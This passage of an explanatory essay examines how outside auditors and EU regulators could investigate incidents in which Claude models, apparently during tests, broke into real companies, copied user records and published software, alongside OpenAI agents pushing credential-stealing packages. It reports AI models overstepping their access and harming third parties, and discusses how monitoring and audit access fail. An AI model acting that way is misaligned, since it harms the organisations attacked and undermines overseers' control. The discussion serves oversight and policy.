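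The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have formed too favourable an impression, even if every sentence in it was true.

Mythos 5, a Claude model, made a similar complaint after Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model called the section largely faithful but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment. Anthropic published these criticisms.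 A developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, and Mythos 5's reasoning had proved unreliable that summer, but an auditor could use its objections as a list of things to investigate.

METR had far more access when it reviewed the report's section on automated research, which covers how much AI is speeding up AI development. It saw a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

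For the four intrusions, Anthropic signed an agreement that lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. These terms are much better than those METR had for the October review, but Anthropic did not have to offer them.

### How much access an auditor needs

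Auditors with black-box access to a model can only send it inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine its weights and activations. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a serious audit needs white-box access and information from outside the model, such as documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

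Their main reason is that nobody can try every input. An auditor who sees only outputs may miss a failure because she never tried an input that triggers it. With the weights, she can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, which makes her search much more efficient. She can also train a copy of the model a little further to see whether its safety training has only hidden dangerous abilities. Black-box access also makes it hard to study the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor may not know whether the model refused or a filter stopped it, and a filter is easier to remove. Casper and colleagues add that explanations based only on outputs are often unreliable and give developers little help in fixing problems.

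METR's pre-release test of Mythos 5 shows how limited black-box access can be. In June, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks through the customer API. The model did so well that the tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. Harder tasks would have helped with this, even without access to the model's weights. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on background trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

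The questions about the intrusions each required a different kind of access.

| Question | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|
| What did the model do? | The full transcript |
| What would have stopped it? | The ability to edit the transcript and rerun the model from the middle |
| Did its statements match its internal state? | The activations, and reliable tools for reading them |
| Why was this model worse than others? | Training records and intermediate versions of the model |

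Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, with light redactions, so anyone can check what the model did. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations affected. To repeat the most informative experiments, an outsider would need to rerun the model with its safeguards off, which Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. But those experiments didn't require reading the weights. On this evidence, Casper and colleagues are right that ordinary black-box access is insufficient, though records from outside the model were more useful here than its internals.

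Companies have serious objections to giving auditors model weights and training records. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any safeguards, and each additional person or computer with access makes theft more likely. A rival could learn from training records how to build a better model. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions to the assessment that METR published in November.

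Casper and colleagues think companies can manage these risks. An auditor could send her analysis to the company's computers and receive only the results, so the weights never leave the company. She could also work in a secure room on the company's premises, under legal duties like those of a financial auditor. These measures deal fairly well with theft but help less with trade secrets, because the auditor may still be unable to publish something important she has learned, and readers then have to trust her.

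The incidents suggest another objection, that testing can be dangerous. Irregular built the environments from which Claude reached real companies, and AISI was running its own exercise when Mythos 5 targeted a real developer. Both had models without the usual safeguards, the sort of access a thorough tester needs. The danger is a reason to require auditors to isolate their tests and watch them as they run, as AISI now plans to do. But it doesn't justify leaving testing to developers, since Anthropic shared responsibility for the faulty configuration and noticed it only months after the earliest incident.

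Full access also does not guarantee that auditors will find every serious problem. Anthropic had the weights, the training data and every transcript, yet its audits before release did not reveal misconduct this severe. It had never tested Claude on a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. An outside auditor with different ideas might have thought to test that situation.

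### What European authorities can demand

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains why it is unclear whether this covers an attack by a model. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

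- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for finished AI systems and didn't adapt it when they later added rules for general-purpose models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so stealing data or breaking into a server might not count. The Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice also include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so a company would be unwise to ignore its interpretation.

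It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to models that nobody has put on the EU market. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, although an internal model that it didn't intend to release was mainly responsible. LawAI thinks the Act may have covered the whole incident because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released while the incident was under way. OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

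The same doubts apply to Claude. Nobody died and no physical property was damaged, so on a narrow reading Anthropic may have had nothing to report. The best argument that the definition itself required a report might concern Opus 4.7, which copied a company's user records. If those users were in the EU, a regulator could try to argue that the incident involved a breach of data-protection obligations. The internal research model is a further problem, because a company might never put such a model on the market.

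LawAI wants the Commission to confirm that attacks by models count and to extend the reporting duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU. It also suggests more lenient treatment for companies that report everything, much as aviation regulators protect people who report safety problems. California's SB 53 has similar gaps, and LawAI recommends that the state require reports of observable events, such as a model getting round its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. Companies and officials would then not have to argue over whether an incident was serious enough to report. The agency would also receive many more reports, including trivial ones, so it would need staff who can tell which ones matter.

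Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models without waiting for reports. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale. For an evaluation, it can request access through a company's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine, whereas METR needed Anthropic's consent for its access.

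Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover tests like the ones in which Claude's intrusions happened, because it exempts research and development on a model before release. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials. It's unclear whether the exemption covers an accidental attack on real companies during a closed test, and a court may have to decide.

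If the Commission investigated the intrusions, it could ask Anthropic for the unredacted transcripts, the method and error rates of its search, and the comparison between the two versions of Mythos 5. It could also have its own experts repeat the reruns in an isolated environment. All of this exists or could be done today. If the Commission asked for the true internal reason Mythos 5 published the software, it would get a much weaker answer, because Anthropic has already looked for that reason with full access to the model and describes its findings as inconclusive.
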